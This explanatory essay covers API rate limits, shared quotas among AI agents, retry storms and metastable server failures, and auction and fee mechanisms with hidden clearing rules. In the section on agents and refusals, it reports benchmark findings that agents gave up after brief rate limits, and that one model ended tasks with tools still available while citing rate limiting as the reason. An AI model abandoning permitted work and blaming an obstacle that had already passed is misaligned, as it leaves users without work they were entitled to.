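When a customer reaches a spending limit it set below Anthropic's cap, most requests return status 400 with an error type for invalid requests. A program that reads only the error type might tell the model to fix a valid request. Some OpenAI endpoints used to return the same code when a customer's traffic grew too fast and when the model was overloaded. OpenAI has since separated the two, so older software may misread the new replies.

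The limit on growth is the hardest to anticipate because it depends on the organization's own past use. Anthropic calls it a ramp limit. Write $P$ for the organization's highest recent use per minute, $s$ for the permitted step above it, $L_0$ for a guaranteed starting amount and $R$ for the ordinary rate limit. Then

$$L = \min\bigl(R,\; \max(L_0,\; P + s)\bigr)$$

In a hypothetical case where the rate limit is 2 million tokens, recent use peaked at 300,000 and the step is 100,000, the ramp limit is 400,000, and Anthropic can refuse anything above it. Anthropic lists no header dedicated to this limit. The error message usually gives the current ramp limit and the step, so an agent can learn the limit by exceeding it.

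Restraint has a small drawback because the ramp limit falls again after a quiet period. An organization whose agents hold back today may have less room to speed up tomorrow. OpenAI's rule of thumb for customers already using a million input tokens per minute is to grow by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. At that pace, going from 1 million to 5 million takes about an hour, even if the ordinary limit is far higher.

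### Allowances that change

Limits also change over the years. An older version of Anthropic's rate-limit page listed limits for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in the tier it displayed, of five requests per minute, 20,000 tokens per minute and 300,000 tokens per day. An agent working at the full token rate would have reached the daily limit in 15 minutes. The current limits for Claude's main interface include no daily token limit, and the per-minute limits are often a hundred times higher. A model that relied on figures from its training data could be far too cautious, or plan around a daily limit that no longer exists. New customers can't rely on the published figures either, because Anthropic may start them on lower limits.

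Subscription plans provide an allowance for a flat fee, and the error messages for refused requests can contain even less information. In March 2026 a customer on an Ultra plan posted one on Google's developer forum, in *429 errors while the agent is going through the tasks*. The message gave a wait of 1.045846877 seconds but not the size of the allowance or how much of it the customer had used, so the customer had no way to plan for the next refusal. The customer reported having to retry every 30 seconds while the agent worked. A single complaint can't show how common this is.

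### Five agents with one remainder

Suppose five agents share a pool with 100 requests left, and it refills too slowly to matter. Each reads "100 remaining" and plans to send 60. Each plan would be safe alone, but together the agents send 300 requests and the provider refuses 200.

If $n$ agents each send $x$ requests when $R$ are left, the number of refusals is $\max(0,\, nx - R)$. Each agent has checked that $x \le R$, but avoiding refusals requires $nx \le R$, which here means at most 20 requests from each of the five agents. An agent can't check this from the header alone, because the header gives $R$ but not $n$. Polli and colleagues ask clients not to exceed the available quota within the stated time, and all five agents have followed that advice.

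The refusals may be spread unevenly among the agents. If the agents' requests arrive one batch after another, the first agent has all 60 of its requests accepted, the second has 40 accepted, and the other three have none accepted. The first agent therefore has no reason to change its plan next time. OpenAI also counts refused requests toward the per-minute limit, so agents that retry immediately can prolong the shortage. Large numbers of retries can also overload a service.

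A more cautious agent could send one request at a time and check the remaining quota after each. If it falls from 100 to 95 after one request, someone else has apparently used four. The GovSim fisher works out the total catch from next month's tonnage in a similar way, but the method is less reliable here. A refilling bucket hides some of the use, and rounding to the nearest thousand tokens hides small requests. The server may also have lowered the number on purpose, to slow all clients down when it is short of capacity. In one of Polli and colleagues' examples, this makes a client's remaining quota drop from 60 units to 20 after one request, and the client might wrongly conclude that others had used 39.

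An organization can avoid the problem by capping each agent at 20 requests. This keeps their total within 100, but an agent with 60 useful requests can't use the quota left by four idle ones. Higher caps would allow that but bring back the risk of refusals. A shared program that sends all five agents' requests could do better than either, because it would have all their planned requests before sending any.

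### Who decides to wait

OpenAI's official client libraries retry many refused requests automatically, so the code often determines whether to retry before the model receives any signal. Programs that respect Retry-After can still handle the same value differently. OpenAI advises that a program stop retrying and postpone the request if the requested delay is longer than the program supports. The weather centre ECMWF caps the wait at five minutes in its *aviso 2.0.0* client software, in case a faulty or hostile server specifies a delay of hours.

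When the program passes a failed tool call to the model, it can flag the result as an error. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) describes two of these flags, one from Anthropic and one in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect models to tools. Client programs are supposed to pass the MCP flag on to the model. A flag alone doesn't give the cause of the failure or the time to wait. An investigator would need both the program's log of HTTP replies and the model's transcript to tell whether the model or its program held back.

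### How agents respond to budgets and refusals

Most of the relevant experiments give one agent a budget of its own. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025), a standard agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 13.77 searches with a budget of 30 and 14.24 with a budget of 100. According to the paper, it worked the same way regardless of its budget, while agents made aware of their budgets adapted their search. But the standard agent used less than half of even the smaller budget, so this is evidence of stopping too soon. It doesn't show what happens when agents want more searches than their budget allows.

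More capable agents aren't necessarily better at keeping track of a budget. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five leading agents on predicting a range for their remaining budget and raising an alert when they were unlikely to finish. The correlation between an agent's general strength and its budget awareness was only about 0.35. Stopping early saved 28–64% of the tokens on runs that failed. In *AllocBench* (2026), frontier models could divide up an abstract budget but did badly at deciding whether building a reusable tool was worth the resources. An agent that can work out a fair share in an arithmetic problem may not apply it during a task.

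Planning methods can also start from the wrong accounting rule. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026) proposes a search method that tracks an exact remaining budget and charges nothing for a failed tool call. An agent using this method that makes ten calls, four of which fail, would record six as used. If the tool counted failed calls toward the limit, as OpenAI does, the true figure would be ten.

In experiments, agents often give up after a request is refused. *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (2026) tested five recent OpenAI models on 24 rate-limit scenarios. When the error message ended with "Wait before retrying.", the agents recovered in 6% of trials on average and made an average of 0.37 tool calls per trial. When the message specified a wait of a few seconds and the call to repeat, they recovered in 88%. For GPT-6 Astra, the recovery rate rose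 from 11% to 89%.

A likely reason is that a model can't wait by itself. It can write text or call a tool, and if neither makes time pass, it may treat "wait" as a reason to end its turn. But the better message added both a rough waiting time and an action, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

An older and weaker model, GPT-4o mini, had a similar problem with advice. *AgentFaultBench* (2026) compared neutral feedback with guidance after tool failures, including rate limits that lasted one or five seconds. The model succeeded in 46 of 48 rate-limit runs with neutral feedback, but failed in 20 of those 46 when it received guidance. In all 20, it still had six tools available but made no further call, and it cited rate limiting in its final answer as the reason the task was incomplete.

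An agent that abandons its task after a refusal, when the limit would have lifted in seconds, could easily appear restrained in a shared pool because it leaves more for the others and lowers the total request count. If the pool refills before anyone else needs it, nobody benefits. A study of restraint would have to record unfinished work as well as refusals.

None of these experiments puts several agents on one quota and changes only whether they can see how much of it is left. They therefore can't show whether seeing the remaining quota makes agents use less so that others can have some. It might even make them use more, if each agent treats the whole remainder as its own.

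### Why providers withhold exact figures

Providers have security reasons to be vague about quotas. Polli and colleagues advise against giving untrusted clients capacity information that an attacker could use to overload a server. If failed requests count toward a shared quota, a malicious client could also send bad requests and watch the remaining quota to learn about another user's traffic.

Exact figures can cause trouble among honest clients too. In another of Polli and colleagues' examples, a policy allows 10,000 units per 1,000 seconds, or 10 per second on average. A client that finds all 10,000 unused with 10 seconds left might divide the remaining units by the remaining time and send 1,000 per second. If many clients receive the same reset time, they may all return at that moment.

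Capacity also changes, so a provider that guaranteed all the remaining quota it reported would have to keep machines idle in case everybody used theirs at once. Anthropic accordingly describes its limits as maximums, "not guaranteed minimums". This shifts the risk to users, whose agents can't rely on the reported quota and must either leave some of it unused, which is wasteful if the service had room, or use it all and risk a refusal.

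These are good reasons to hide a service's total load from strangers, but much weaker reasons to hide a customer's own quota from that customer. OpenAI and Anthropic already disclose most quota information to their customers. The five agents lacked one another's plans, which their organization could have shared without learning anything more from the provider.

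## Hidden server load and the effect of retries

An organization can keep its agents within a quota by sharing their plans, but the provider's servers also handle requests from every other customer. An agent can't see the total load, only how long its own requests take and whether they fail. Neither signal reveals much while a server has spare capacity. Once that capacity runs out, many clients (the programs that send requests) retry their failed requests, which adds to the load.

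### Response time as a sign of load

In the simplest model of a server, requests arrive at random and wait in a single queue. On average $\lambda$ arrive per second and the server can complete $\mu$ per second. As long as $\lambda < \mu$, the mean time from a request's arrival to its completion is

$$W = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}$$

If the server can complete 100 requests per second, a request takes 10 milliseconds on average when the server is idle, 20 milliseconds when 50 requests arrive per second, and one second when 99 do. The table also gives the standard result for ten servers that share one queue and can each complete 10 requests per second.

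| Capacity in use | Mean time, one fast server | Mean time, ten slower servers |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 10 ms | 100 ms |
| 50% | 20 ms | 101 ms |
| 80% | 50 ms | 120 ms |
| 90% | 100 ms | 167 ms |
| 95% | 200 ms | 265 ms |
| 99% | 1,000 ms | 1,064 ms |

With ten servers, increasing the load from zero to half of capacity adds about one millisecond of delay, which ordinary network variation would hide. By the time the delay is obvious, the service has little spare capacity.

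A client that knew $\mu$ could in principle measure $W$ and solve for the load, since $\lambda = \mu - 1/W$. But individual response times vary widely. In the single-server model their standard deviation equals their mean, so a client would need roughly 80 replies to distinguish a load of 50% from one of 60%, and the load may change while it collects them. Response times from a language model are harder to interpret because a long answer takes longer than a short one even on an idle machine.

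Response times can also depend on a customer's earlier use. Microsoft, whose Azure cloud service hosts OpenAI's models, sets a monthly usage tier for each model, such as 32 billion tokens for GPT-5. Once a customer exceeds the tier, latency may more than double, especially when demand is high. The tier covers everything the customer runs, so an agent may get slow replies partly because of what the customer's other agents did earlier in the month.

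### Refusals within the quota

On 25 January 2026, Azure refused about 19,000 requests from one customer in under five hours. In *Rate limited even though we didnt have high traffic*, the customer (Šimůnek, 2026) reported using about 18,000 tokens per minute, 0.6% of a limit of 3 million. The error message mentioned high demand and advised retrying after six seconds. A moderator on Microsoft's forum replied that the shared servers had been saturated and that Azure has no metric that warns customers beforehand.

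The customer's figure probably understates the traffic, because Azure's token metrics include only successful requests. Even so, the 19,000 refused requests over that period average about 65 per minute, and each would have had to count for about 46,000 tokens to fill a limit of 3 million per minute. A shortage of shared capacity is a much more likely explanation.

Microsoft's formal documentation supports most of the moderator's answer. According to Microsoft, pay-as-you-go customers share a pool of machines, and Azure can return status code 429 because the pool is short of capacity. Azure can also temporarily lower one customer's limit, usually for a few hours. The lower limit then appears in the headers of each reply, so a program can compare it with the configured limit. The moderator was therefore slightly too pessimistic about warnings, although the headers don't show how busy the pool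 is.

Google Cloud tells pay-as-you-go customers that a 429 error means there is temporary contention for a shared resource, not that they have reached a fixed quota. Anthropic uses a separate code, 529, when its API is overloaded, which can happen when traffic is high across all users. An agent needs to know its provider's conventions to tell whether its own usage or total demand caused an error.

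Whether the problem is a capacity shortage or a quota limit affects what the agent should do. According to Microsoft, many customers mistake a capacity shortage for a quota problem and ask for a larger quota, which doesn't add capacity. Sending fewer requests also achieves little if only one small customer does it. Šimůnek's requests were probably a tiny part of the load on those servers, so the shortage would have continued without them.

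### How retries multiply demand

Suppose users together send 120 new requests per round to a server that can complete 100. If nobody retries, the server refuses 20 each round. Now suppose users try each request up to four times, once per round, and the server picks at random which requests to accept.

Let $q$ be the share of attempts that the server refuses once the pattern has settled. Each round it receives 120 first attempts, $120q$ second attempts, $120q^2$ third attempts and $120q^3$ fourth attempts. If the total is $A$, then

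$$A = 120\,(1 + q + q^2 + q^3), \qquad (1-q)A = 100$$

Multiplying the first equation by $1-q$ gives $120(1-q^4) = 100$, so $q^4 = 1/6$ and $q \approx 0.64$. The server receives about 277 attempts per round and refuses 64% of them. Retries turn a 20% excess into a load 2.8 times the capacity. The same calculation works for other limits on the number of attempts.

| Attempts allowed per request | Attempts refused | Arrivals per round | Requests completed |
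|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 120 | 100 |
| 2 | 41% | 169 | 100 |
| 4 | 64% | 277 | 100 |
| 6 | 74% | 387 | 100 |
| 11 | 85% | 665 | 100 |

Each user has a reason to retry whatever the others do, but retries don't help users as a group, because the server completes 100 requests per round with or without them. When everyone makes up to four attempts, 83% of requests eventually succeed, while a user who tried only once would succeed 36% of the time. If nobody retried, a single attempt would succeed 83% of the time.

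In practice, retries make the group do worse because refusing a request also takes some work. If each refusal takes the server a tenth as much work as a completed request, it completes about 98 requests per round without retries but only 72 when every agent makes up to four attempts.

Retries also make the refusal rate a poor guide to how much work people want done. A client that saw 64% of its attempts fail could reasonably conclude that demand was nearly three times capacity, when the work people wanted done exceeded capacity by only 20%. The client can't see how many of the other clients' requests are retries, and neither can the provider unless its software labels them.

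When several layers of software each retry failed requests independently, the number of attempts can multiply. Microsoft warns programmers about this. Its official Python client makes up to three attempts by default, so wrapping it in a separate retry tool that makes up to six can turn one request into 18. An agent adds another layer. If the model reads the final error and repeats the call twice, the total can reach 54, although the transcript shows only three calls.

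### Overload that outlasts its cause

In the calculation above, the overload would end soon after new demand fell below 100 per round. Some real systems stay overloaded even after demand returns to normal. A temporary shock starts the overload, and the system's own reaction sustains it. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) calls this a metastable failure, a term that covers breakdowns engineers had known by names such as "retry storm" and "death spiral". In a generally favourable blog review, Brooker (2021) thought the paper overstated how new the idea was, because similar problems were already known in control engineering, health care and operations research.

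*Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated server that can complete 10 requests per second and normally receives 5. Its client waits five seconds for each reply and retries up to five times. The researchers raised the load to 15 requests per second for ten minutes, then returned it to 5. The server recovered within the remaining 30 minutes of the simulation when its queue was limited to 35 requests, but not when the queue could hold 150.

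The difference comes from the waiting times. A full queue of 150 requests takes about 15 seconds to clear, but the client stops waiting after five, so the server spends its time on requests the client has already abandoned and resent. With up to six attempts each, 5 new requests per second can produce 30 arrivals per second, which is enough to keep the queue full. A full queue of 35 clears in about 3.5 seconds, so the client usually receives answers to accepted requests in time. The server refuses more requests during the surge when the queue is shorter, but the client learns of each refusal immediately instead of waiting five seconds to time out.

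Isaacs and colleagues reproduced the failure with a test service on Amazon's cloud. The service did no real work, so the test confirms the queueing effect but doesn't show how often such failures happen in practice.

*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) surveyed published incident reports and examined 22 apparent metastable failures at 11 organizations. Retries sustained more than half of them. Most of the outages of known length lasted hours, and one at IBM lasted just over three days. The paper also attributed at least four of 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services over a decade to metastable failures. Many cases had to be judged from incomplete reports. Companies also mainly publish reports on severe incidents, so the sample probably makes metastable failures look worse than they usually are.

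A service can be vulnerable to such a failure while working normally. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, a database can handle 300 requests per second. Its operator adds a cache, a store of recent answers, which handles 90% of requests, so the service can now accept 3,000 per second. Users see fast replies and no refusals. If the cache fails, all 3,000 requests per second go to the database, ten times what it can handle. Even an exact report of the load wouldn't have warned users, because the capacity fell while the load stayed the same.

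### Waiting, limiting and stopping retries

Exponential backoff is the most common remedy. A client waits briefly after the first failure and doubles the wait after each further one. Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* on a simulated server that could complete 35 requests per step and normally received 30. When clients retried every four steps, a long enough surge left the server permanently overloaded. Switching to exponential backoff eliminated the failure.

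Backoff worked there because the server had spare capacity after the surge, and longer waits moved retries into that period. It helps much less when new demand stays above capacity. In the example with 120 new requests per round, clients make up to four attempts each even when they wait longer. Once the pattern settles, 277 attempts still arrive per round, including retries of older requests.

A client may also run out of attempts before the shortage ends. In a forum post titled *~4–5% 429 RESOURCE_EXHAUSTED Errors on Vertex AI*, a Google Cloud customer with low usage reported that about 4.6% of 1,987 requests failed after up to five retries with exponential backoff. If attempts failed independently, this would require about 60% of them to fail. The customer described intermittent spikes, so a likelier explanation is that some shortages outlasted the whole series of retries. This evidence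 comes from one customer's unverified account.

Backoff alone can also make clients return together. Suppose a server that can complete 100 requests per second refuses 1,000 clients at once. If they all wait exactly one second, it has to refuse 900 of them again. Jitter, a random addition to each wait, spreads them out. With waits chosen at random from a ten-second range, about 100 clients return each second. But ten seconds is right only for this number of clients, and no client has that number. Doubling the range after each failure lets clients find a suitable range by trial and error, though the server refuses more requests in the meantime.

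A retry budget limits retries to a share of a program's new requests, for example 10%. A 10% budget would reduce the 277 arrivals per round to at most 132. In Isaacs and colleagues' example, it would limit the normal load to 5.5 requests per second, so a server that can complete 10 would work through its backlog. A cap on attempts per request is weaker. The client in that example had such a cap and still kept the server overloaded, and Farahbakhsh and colleagues also note that limiting the number of retries doesn't remove the problem.

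A client can follow a retry budget without any information about the server, but it abandons some requests that another attempt would have saved. A retry budget also works poorly for a single agent that sends few requests. If the budget is 10% of requests, for example, an agent that has sent five can't retry any of them. A retry budget therefore makes more sense for a client that handles many agents' requests.

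After several failures, a circuit breaker stops a program from sending any requests for a set period, then lets it try a single one. If that request succeeds, normal traffic resumes. The pause gives an overloaded server time to recover, but one success shows only that the server had room for one request. If many clients resume at once, they can overload it again.

Google Cloud suggests putting a circuit breaker between an application and its language models, so the application can switch to another model when one fails. It advises developers to test this carefully, because different models give different answers. Switching also moves the load to another service, whose spare capacity the agent can't see either.

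In Farahbakhsh and colleagues' model, a server could also avoid the lasting overload by handling new requests before retries, without making clients wait longer between attempts. This requires the server to recognize retries. The most common emergency measure in Huang and colleagues' survey was load shedding, which means deliberately slowing or dropping requests. Operators used it in over 55% of the incidents. It restores service for some users by refusing others, including some who did not cause the overload.

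All of these remedies start during or after a failure. Internet routers can give an earlier warning called explicit congestion notification. When a router's queue starts to grow, it marks data packets before it has to drop any. The receiver reports the mark to the sender, which then slows down. Azure's temporarily lowered limit can serve a similar purpose, since a program that sees it in a successful reply can reduce its traffic before the next refusal.

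Early warnings work only if clients respond to them. The networking software on each computer slows down when it receives congestion marks, but whether an AI agent slows down depends on how the program around it was written. A client that ignores the warnings may even get capacity that others have given up.

### Outages and bots on public sites

Several AI services have had more disruptions as their use has grown. The internet-testing company Ookla counted six major disruption days across leading AI platforms in the United States in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026 (Broadband Breakfast, *Ookla*, 2026). Claude had 39 of the 51, Gemini seven, Copilot three and ChatGPT two.

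These figures come from complaints that users sent to Downdetector, a website that tracks outages. Ookla counted a day as a major disruption if a service received more than ten times its normal number of reports. A service that normally receives 20 reports passes that mark at just over 200, while one that normally receives 2,000 needs over 20,000, so the ranking doesn't directly compare the amount of disruption. The complaints also don't identify the cause, which could be a fault in the application, the cloud infrastructure or the login system, so the data can't show how many of these days involved overload or retries.

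Isaacs and colleagues do cite outages at OpenAI and Amazon Web Services as examples of the widespread collapse that metastable failures can cause.

Agents and other bots also put load on ordinary websites, whose operators often have far less spare capacity than a cloud provider. In *Sorry for the outages*, a notice to readers, the AI news site The Decoder blamed bots for making its pages hard to reach from 17 May. The site lost its database connection several times over a weekend. Its hosting provider then blocked one user agent (the name a program uses to identify itself to a website), which reduced the traffic but also locked out some readers.

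The Decoder suspected Perplexity, a company that runs an AI search service, but published no traffic figures or other evidence to confirm this. The notice also doesn't distinguish crawlers that collect pages for training or a search index from agents that fetch a page because a user has just asked a question. A training crawler can usually come back at night without inconveniencing anyone, but an agent that postpones its request keeps a person waiting. The two can look identical to an overloaded server, because each request includes an address and a name the sender chose, but not the reason for the request.

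## Auctions whose clearing bidders cannot see

If a crowded server charged a price that rose and fell with demand, users whose requests could wait would have a reason to come back when the price was lower. If the price rose until demand matched capacity, each user would only have to compare it with what the request was worth to them. They wouldn't need to know the server's load or how many other people were using it.

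Auctions for computing time and advertising space set such a price from users' bids, but bidders often can't see how. Bidders who learn only whether they won miss most of the information a price could have given them.

### From a bid to a result

Suppose a provider rents out machines by the hour, and five agents each want one. They send sealed bids of 10, 8, 7, 6 and 4 cents, so none of them sees what the others offered. The provider may also ignore bids below a reserve price, which it can keep secret.

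The provider then clears the auction, which means deciding who gets a machine and at what price. It gives its $N$ machines to the highest bidders whose bids meet the reserve. Every winner pays the highest losing bid or the reserve, whichever is greater. The provider then tells each agent whether it won. An advertising auction can follow the same steps, with slots on a web page instead of machines.

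The table shows the outcomes of the same five bids when machines are scarce and when the provider has plenty but sets a high reserve price.

| | Scarce machines | High reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Machines available | 3 | 10 |
| Hidden reserve | None | 6 cents |
| Winning bids | 10, 8, 7 | 10, 8, 7, 6 |
| Price paid | 6 cents | 6 cents |
| Idle machines | 0 | 6 |
| Result for the 4-cent bid | Lost | Lost |

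The agent that bid 4 cents gets the same reply in both cases. Publishing the price wouldn't help it tell them apart, because the price is 6 cents either way. Write $b$ for the agent's bid, $r$ for the reserve and $m$ for the $N$th-highest bid among the other agents (zero if there are fewer than $N$ others). Ignoring ties, the agent wins if

$$b \ge r \quad\text{and}\quad b > m$$

A loss means that at least one of these conditions failed, but the agent can't tell which.

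Raising its bid to 7.5 cents wins the agent a machine in both cases, but the effect on other agents differs. If machines are scarce, it takes one from the agent that bid 7 cents and raises the price to 7 cents for the other winners. If the reserve price had blocked its earlier bid, it uses a machine that would have stood idle, and nobody pays more.

The provider can also create scarcity by selling fewer machines than it has, and no bidder could distinguish this from a real shortage. With ten machines, these bids and no reserve, it would earn nothing by serving all five agents, because there would be no losing bid to set the price. It would earn the most, 18 cents, by selling only three.

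How much the missing information hurts a bidder depends on the payment rule. When winners pay a price that their own bids don't affect, an agent can bid what the machine is worth to it. In a first-price auction, where winners pay their own bids, it has to guess the lowest bid that will win. If that bid is somewhere between 0 and 16 cents, an agent that learns only whether it won needs four well-chosen bids to narrow it to a one-cent range. This works only if the threshold doesn't change in the meantime. An agent that always wins may be overpaying every time, and to find out it has to bid less and risk losing the auction.

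### Amazon's spot market

Amazon ran an auction of this kind for spare computing capacity, which it rents out as "spot instances". When it launched the service in late 2009, customers bid the highest hourly price they would pay. A customer's machine ran until the spot price rose above the bid, and everyone paid the spot price. Amazon published that price, but not the bids or how it set the price. Its description implied that customers' bids determined the price.

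Agmon Ben-Yehuda, Ben-Yehuda and colleagues (2013), in *Deconstructing Amazon EC2 Spot Instance Pricing*, tested this impression on 64 price histories, mainly from the first half of 2010. The histories covered eight machine types, two operating systems and four regions. For each possible bid, the researchers calculated the share of time it would have been high enough to keep a machine running.

Within a narrow band of prices, this share rose linearly with the bid. A bid at the top of the band was usually high enough for more than 95% of the time. The same pattern appeared across regions and machine types, which would be unlikely if thousands of separate bids had produced it. Customers also had little reason to bid inside the band, since bidding slightly more would have protected them from almost all interruptions.

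Agmon Ben-Yehuda and colleagues concluded that Amazon was probably drawing a hidden reserve price at random from within the band. In eight of the histories, each price change tended to reverse about 70% of the previous one, with random noise on top. Simulated auctions reproduced the straight line when the reserve moved in this way, but not when it was constant. On average, prices rose above the band only 2% of the time. The rest of the time, according to the researchers, they hardly ever reflected real bids.

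The researchers inferred this from prices, since they saw neither Amazon's algorithm nor the bids. Later events support the inference. The band disappeared in 2011, and one price then stayed constant throughout October except for a change in its minimum. Customers probably didn't change their bids that abruptly on their own. Amazon took bids for years, but the 98% figure covers only a few months of 2010.

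The researchers also suspected that Amazon usually had more spare machines than customers wanted. If so, many losing bidders waited while machines stood idle, as in the high-reserve column. Other researchers had used the same price histories as evidence of customer demand, but people can misjudge scarcity even from a complete record of prices if they don't know the seller's rule.

In November 2017 Amazon replaced the auction with prices that adjust gradually to long-term supply and demand (AWS, *Amazon EC2 Spot introduces new pricing model*, 2017). Under this model, prices change over days and weeks, and customers do not bid (Chelupati and Pary, *New Amazon EC2 Spot pricing model*). Under the current rules, Amazon sets the price, and customers pay the price in effect while their machines run (AWS, *Amazon EC2 Spot Instances Pricing*).

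A price that changes slowly is easier to plan around, but it contains little information about a current shortage. If demand jumps, the price can't rise fast enough to ration the machines, so Amazon has to turn some customers away or take machines back. According to Rackspace's *History of Spot Instances*, Rackspace revived the auction model in 2024 "with full transparency", though this is a vendor's description of its own product.

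### Ethereum's base fee

Ethereum, a blockchain on which people run programs and transfer money, has a pricing rule that anyone can check. It groups transactions into blocks, about one every 12 seconds, and measures their computing work in units called gas. Originally users competed for space in a first-price auction and had to guess what to bid. Since August 2021 they have paid a base fee per unit of gas, under a proposal by Buterin, Conner and colleagues (2019). The fee for each block depends on how full the last one was:

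$$b(t+1) = b(t)\left[1 + \frac{1}{8}\cdot\frac{g(t)-T}{T}\right]$$

Here $b(t)$ is the base fee in block $t$, $g(t)$ is the gas used and $T$ is the target, which is half the maximum gas per block. A full block uses $2T$ and raises the fee by 12.5%, and an empty block lowers it by 12.5%. Users can see the fee before they decide whether to pay it, and can add a tip to have their transactions included sooner.

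The base fee can lag far behind a sudden rise in demand. Reijsbergen, Sridhar and colleagues found in *Transaction Fees on a Honeymoon* (2021) that on 14 August 2021 the average price users offered rose from about 41 to 1,360 gwei (billionths of Ethereum's currency unit) within two blocks. Rising by 12.5% per block, the base fee would need 30 full blocks to increase by the same factor. Until it catches up, users have to outbid one another with tips, much as they did in the old auction.

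Even when demand is steady, the fee may not settle. *Dynamical Analysis of the EIP-1559 Ethereum Fee Market* (Leonardos, Monnot and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a block holds 1,000 transactions and the target is 500. For every block, 3,000 users arrive, willing to pay between 200 and 230. At a fee of 210, 2,000 of them want to get in, so the block fills and the fee rises to about 236. Nobody will pay that, so the next block is empty. The fee then falls to about 207, and the following block fills again. Blocks swing between full and empty because the users value space almost equally, so each fee attracts either most of them or none.

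Someone who watched only the fee would miss most of this, because the fee moves by about an eighth while the load goes from full to empty. Reijsbergen and colleagues saw the same pattern in real data from just after the August rush. Over 450 blocks, the base fee stayed between 25 and 35 gwei while block sizes swung between empty and full.

Despite these swings, the rule keeps the average block size close to the target. Leonardos, Reijsbergen and colleagues proved in *Optimality Despite Chaos in Fee Markets* (2022) that the long-run average block can exceed the target by at most about 6.27%, even when the fee is chaotic. The observed excess was 2.9% at first and 2.0% after Ethereum changed how it creates blocks. The average can exceed the target because, as *Transaction Fee Mechanism Design for the Ethereum Blockchain* (2020) points out, a full block followed by an empty one leaves the fee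 at 63/64 of its earlier value. Keeping the fee steady therefore takes slightly more full blocks than empty ones.

### When swings grow

The standard economic model of such swings is the cobweb, named after the pattern it makes on a graph of supply and demand. Suppose buyers decide how many machines to rent after seeing the last round's price. Let $q^*$ and $p^*$ be the quantity and price at which nobody would want to change anything. If the price is one cent above $p^*$, buyers together rent $\alpha$ fewer machines next time. If they rent one machine more than $q^*$, the price in that round is $\beta$ cents higher. Then

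$$q(t+1) - q^* = -\alpha\,(p(t) - p^*), \qquad p(t) - p^* = \beta\,(q(t) - q^*)$$

Substituting the second equation into the first gives

$$q(t+1) - q^* = -\alpha\beta\,(q(t) - q^*)$$

Each deviation is $\alpha\beta$ times as large as the last, in the opposite direction. If $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 0.4$, the product is 0.8, and an excess of 10 machines becomes a shortfall of 8, then an excess of 6.4. If $\beta$ is 0.6 instead, the product is 1.2, and the same excess becomes a shortfall of 12, then an excess of 14.4. Swings grow whenever $\alpha\beta$ exceeds 1, until they hit a limit such as zero demand or full capacity.

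The demand response $\alpha$ is the sum of all the buyers' responses. If each agent rents, on average, a tenth of a machine less per extra cent, 20 agents give $\alpha = 2$ and 40 give $\alpha = 4$. If $\beta$ stays at 0.4, doubling the number of agents raises the product $\alpha\beta$ from 0.8 to 1.6 and makes the market unstable, although no agent has become more sensitive to price. This is a case of synchronization, in which many agents make the same choice at the same time because they received the same information. An agent can't calculate $\alpha\beta$ from the price alone because it doesn't know how the others will respond.

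Ethereum's rule has a looser limit because each new fee starts from the old one. In *On the (In)stability of Adaptive Fee Mechanisms in Multi-Chain Systems* (Zhou, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), $\delta$ is the update rate (1/8 on Ethereum) and $\lambda$ is the percentage fall in demand when the fee rises by 1%. If the fee is a small fraction $x$ too high, demand falls short of the target by a fraction $\lambda x$, and the rule cuts the fee by a fraction $\delta\lambda x$. The remaining error is $(1 - \delta\lambda)x$, which shrinks if $\delta\lambda < 2$, or $\lambda < 16$ on Ethereum.

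Zhou and colleagues cite estimates of $\lambda$ between 9.09 and 16.29, with 12.45 preferred, and conclude that Ethereum is stable. The top of that range is slightly over the limit, so the conclusion is less secure than they suggest. Even at 12.45, each error is followed by one 56% as large in the opposite direction. Random changes in demand could therefore keep block sizes swinging under a stable rule, which may be part of what happened in August 2021. An extra block of delay would halve the limit if all demand responded to the older fee, putting 12.45 well over it.

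Anchuri and Mamageishvili (2026), in *Price Elasticity of Gas Demand on L1 and L2*, found a much lower estimate for 2025, with a 10% rise in the fee reducing gas use by about 0.06%. But they held the number of transactions fixed, so their estimate leaves out users who respond to a high fee by not transacting. It therefore can't replace $\lambda$ in the stability condition.

### Learning from wins and losses

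In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026), language-model agents compete in a series of auctions. One of the bidding strategies for first-price auctions learns only from whether each bid won. The agent bids a fraction $\xi$ of what it thinks winning is worth, so at $\xi = 0.8$ it bids 8 for something it values at 10. The strategy treats a win as a sign that the bid was too high and a loss as a sign that it was too low. A small neural network separate from the language model learns the bidding policy, so success with this method wouldn't show that a language model can work out a hidden threshold by reasoning about its results.

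Experiments in which the model itself bids often test something other than hidden clearing. The main experiments in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) are single auctions, so bidders have no earlier results to learn from. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) comes closer. It repeats a 2008 experiment on people, using language models as the bidders. Each simulated bidder makes 100 decisions, and each decision applies to ten auctions. Some bidders learn the winning price and how much profit they missed by losing. Others learn the second-highest bid and how much they overpaid when they won, and a third group learns both. The design could also test hidden clearing if it added a reserve price that changes without notice and a group of bidders who learn only whether they won or lost.

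A bidder can also do badly with all the information it needs. *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (2026) gave small reasoning models the probability of winning at each possible bid, which real bidders would have to estimate. The Qwen models and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model still lost value, mainly because an output limit cut their reasoning short. When they could finish within 4,096 tokens, they recovered 99–100% of the lost value. Researchers studying hidden prices would need to rule out this kind of failure before attributing losses to missing information.

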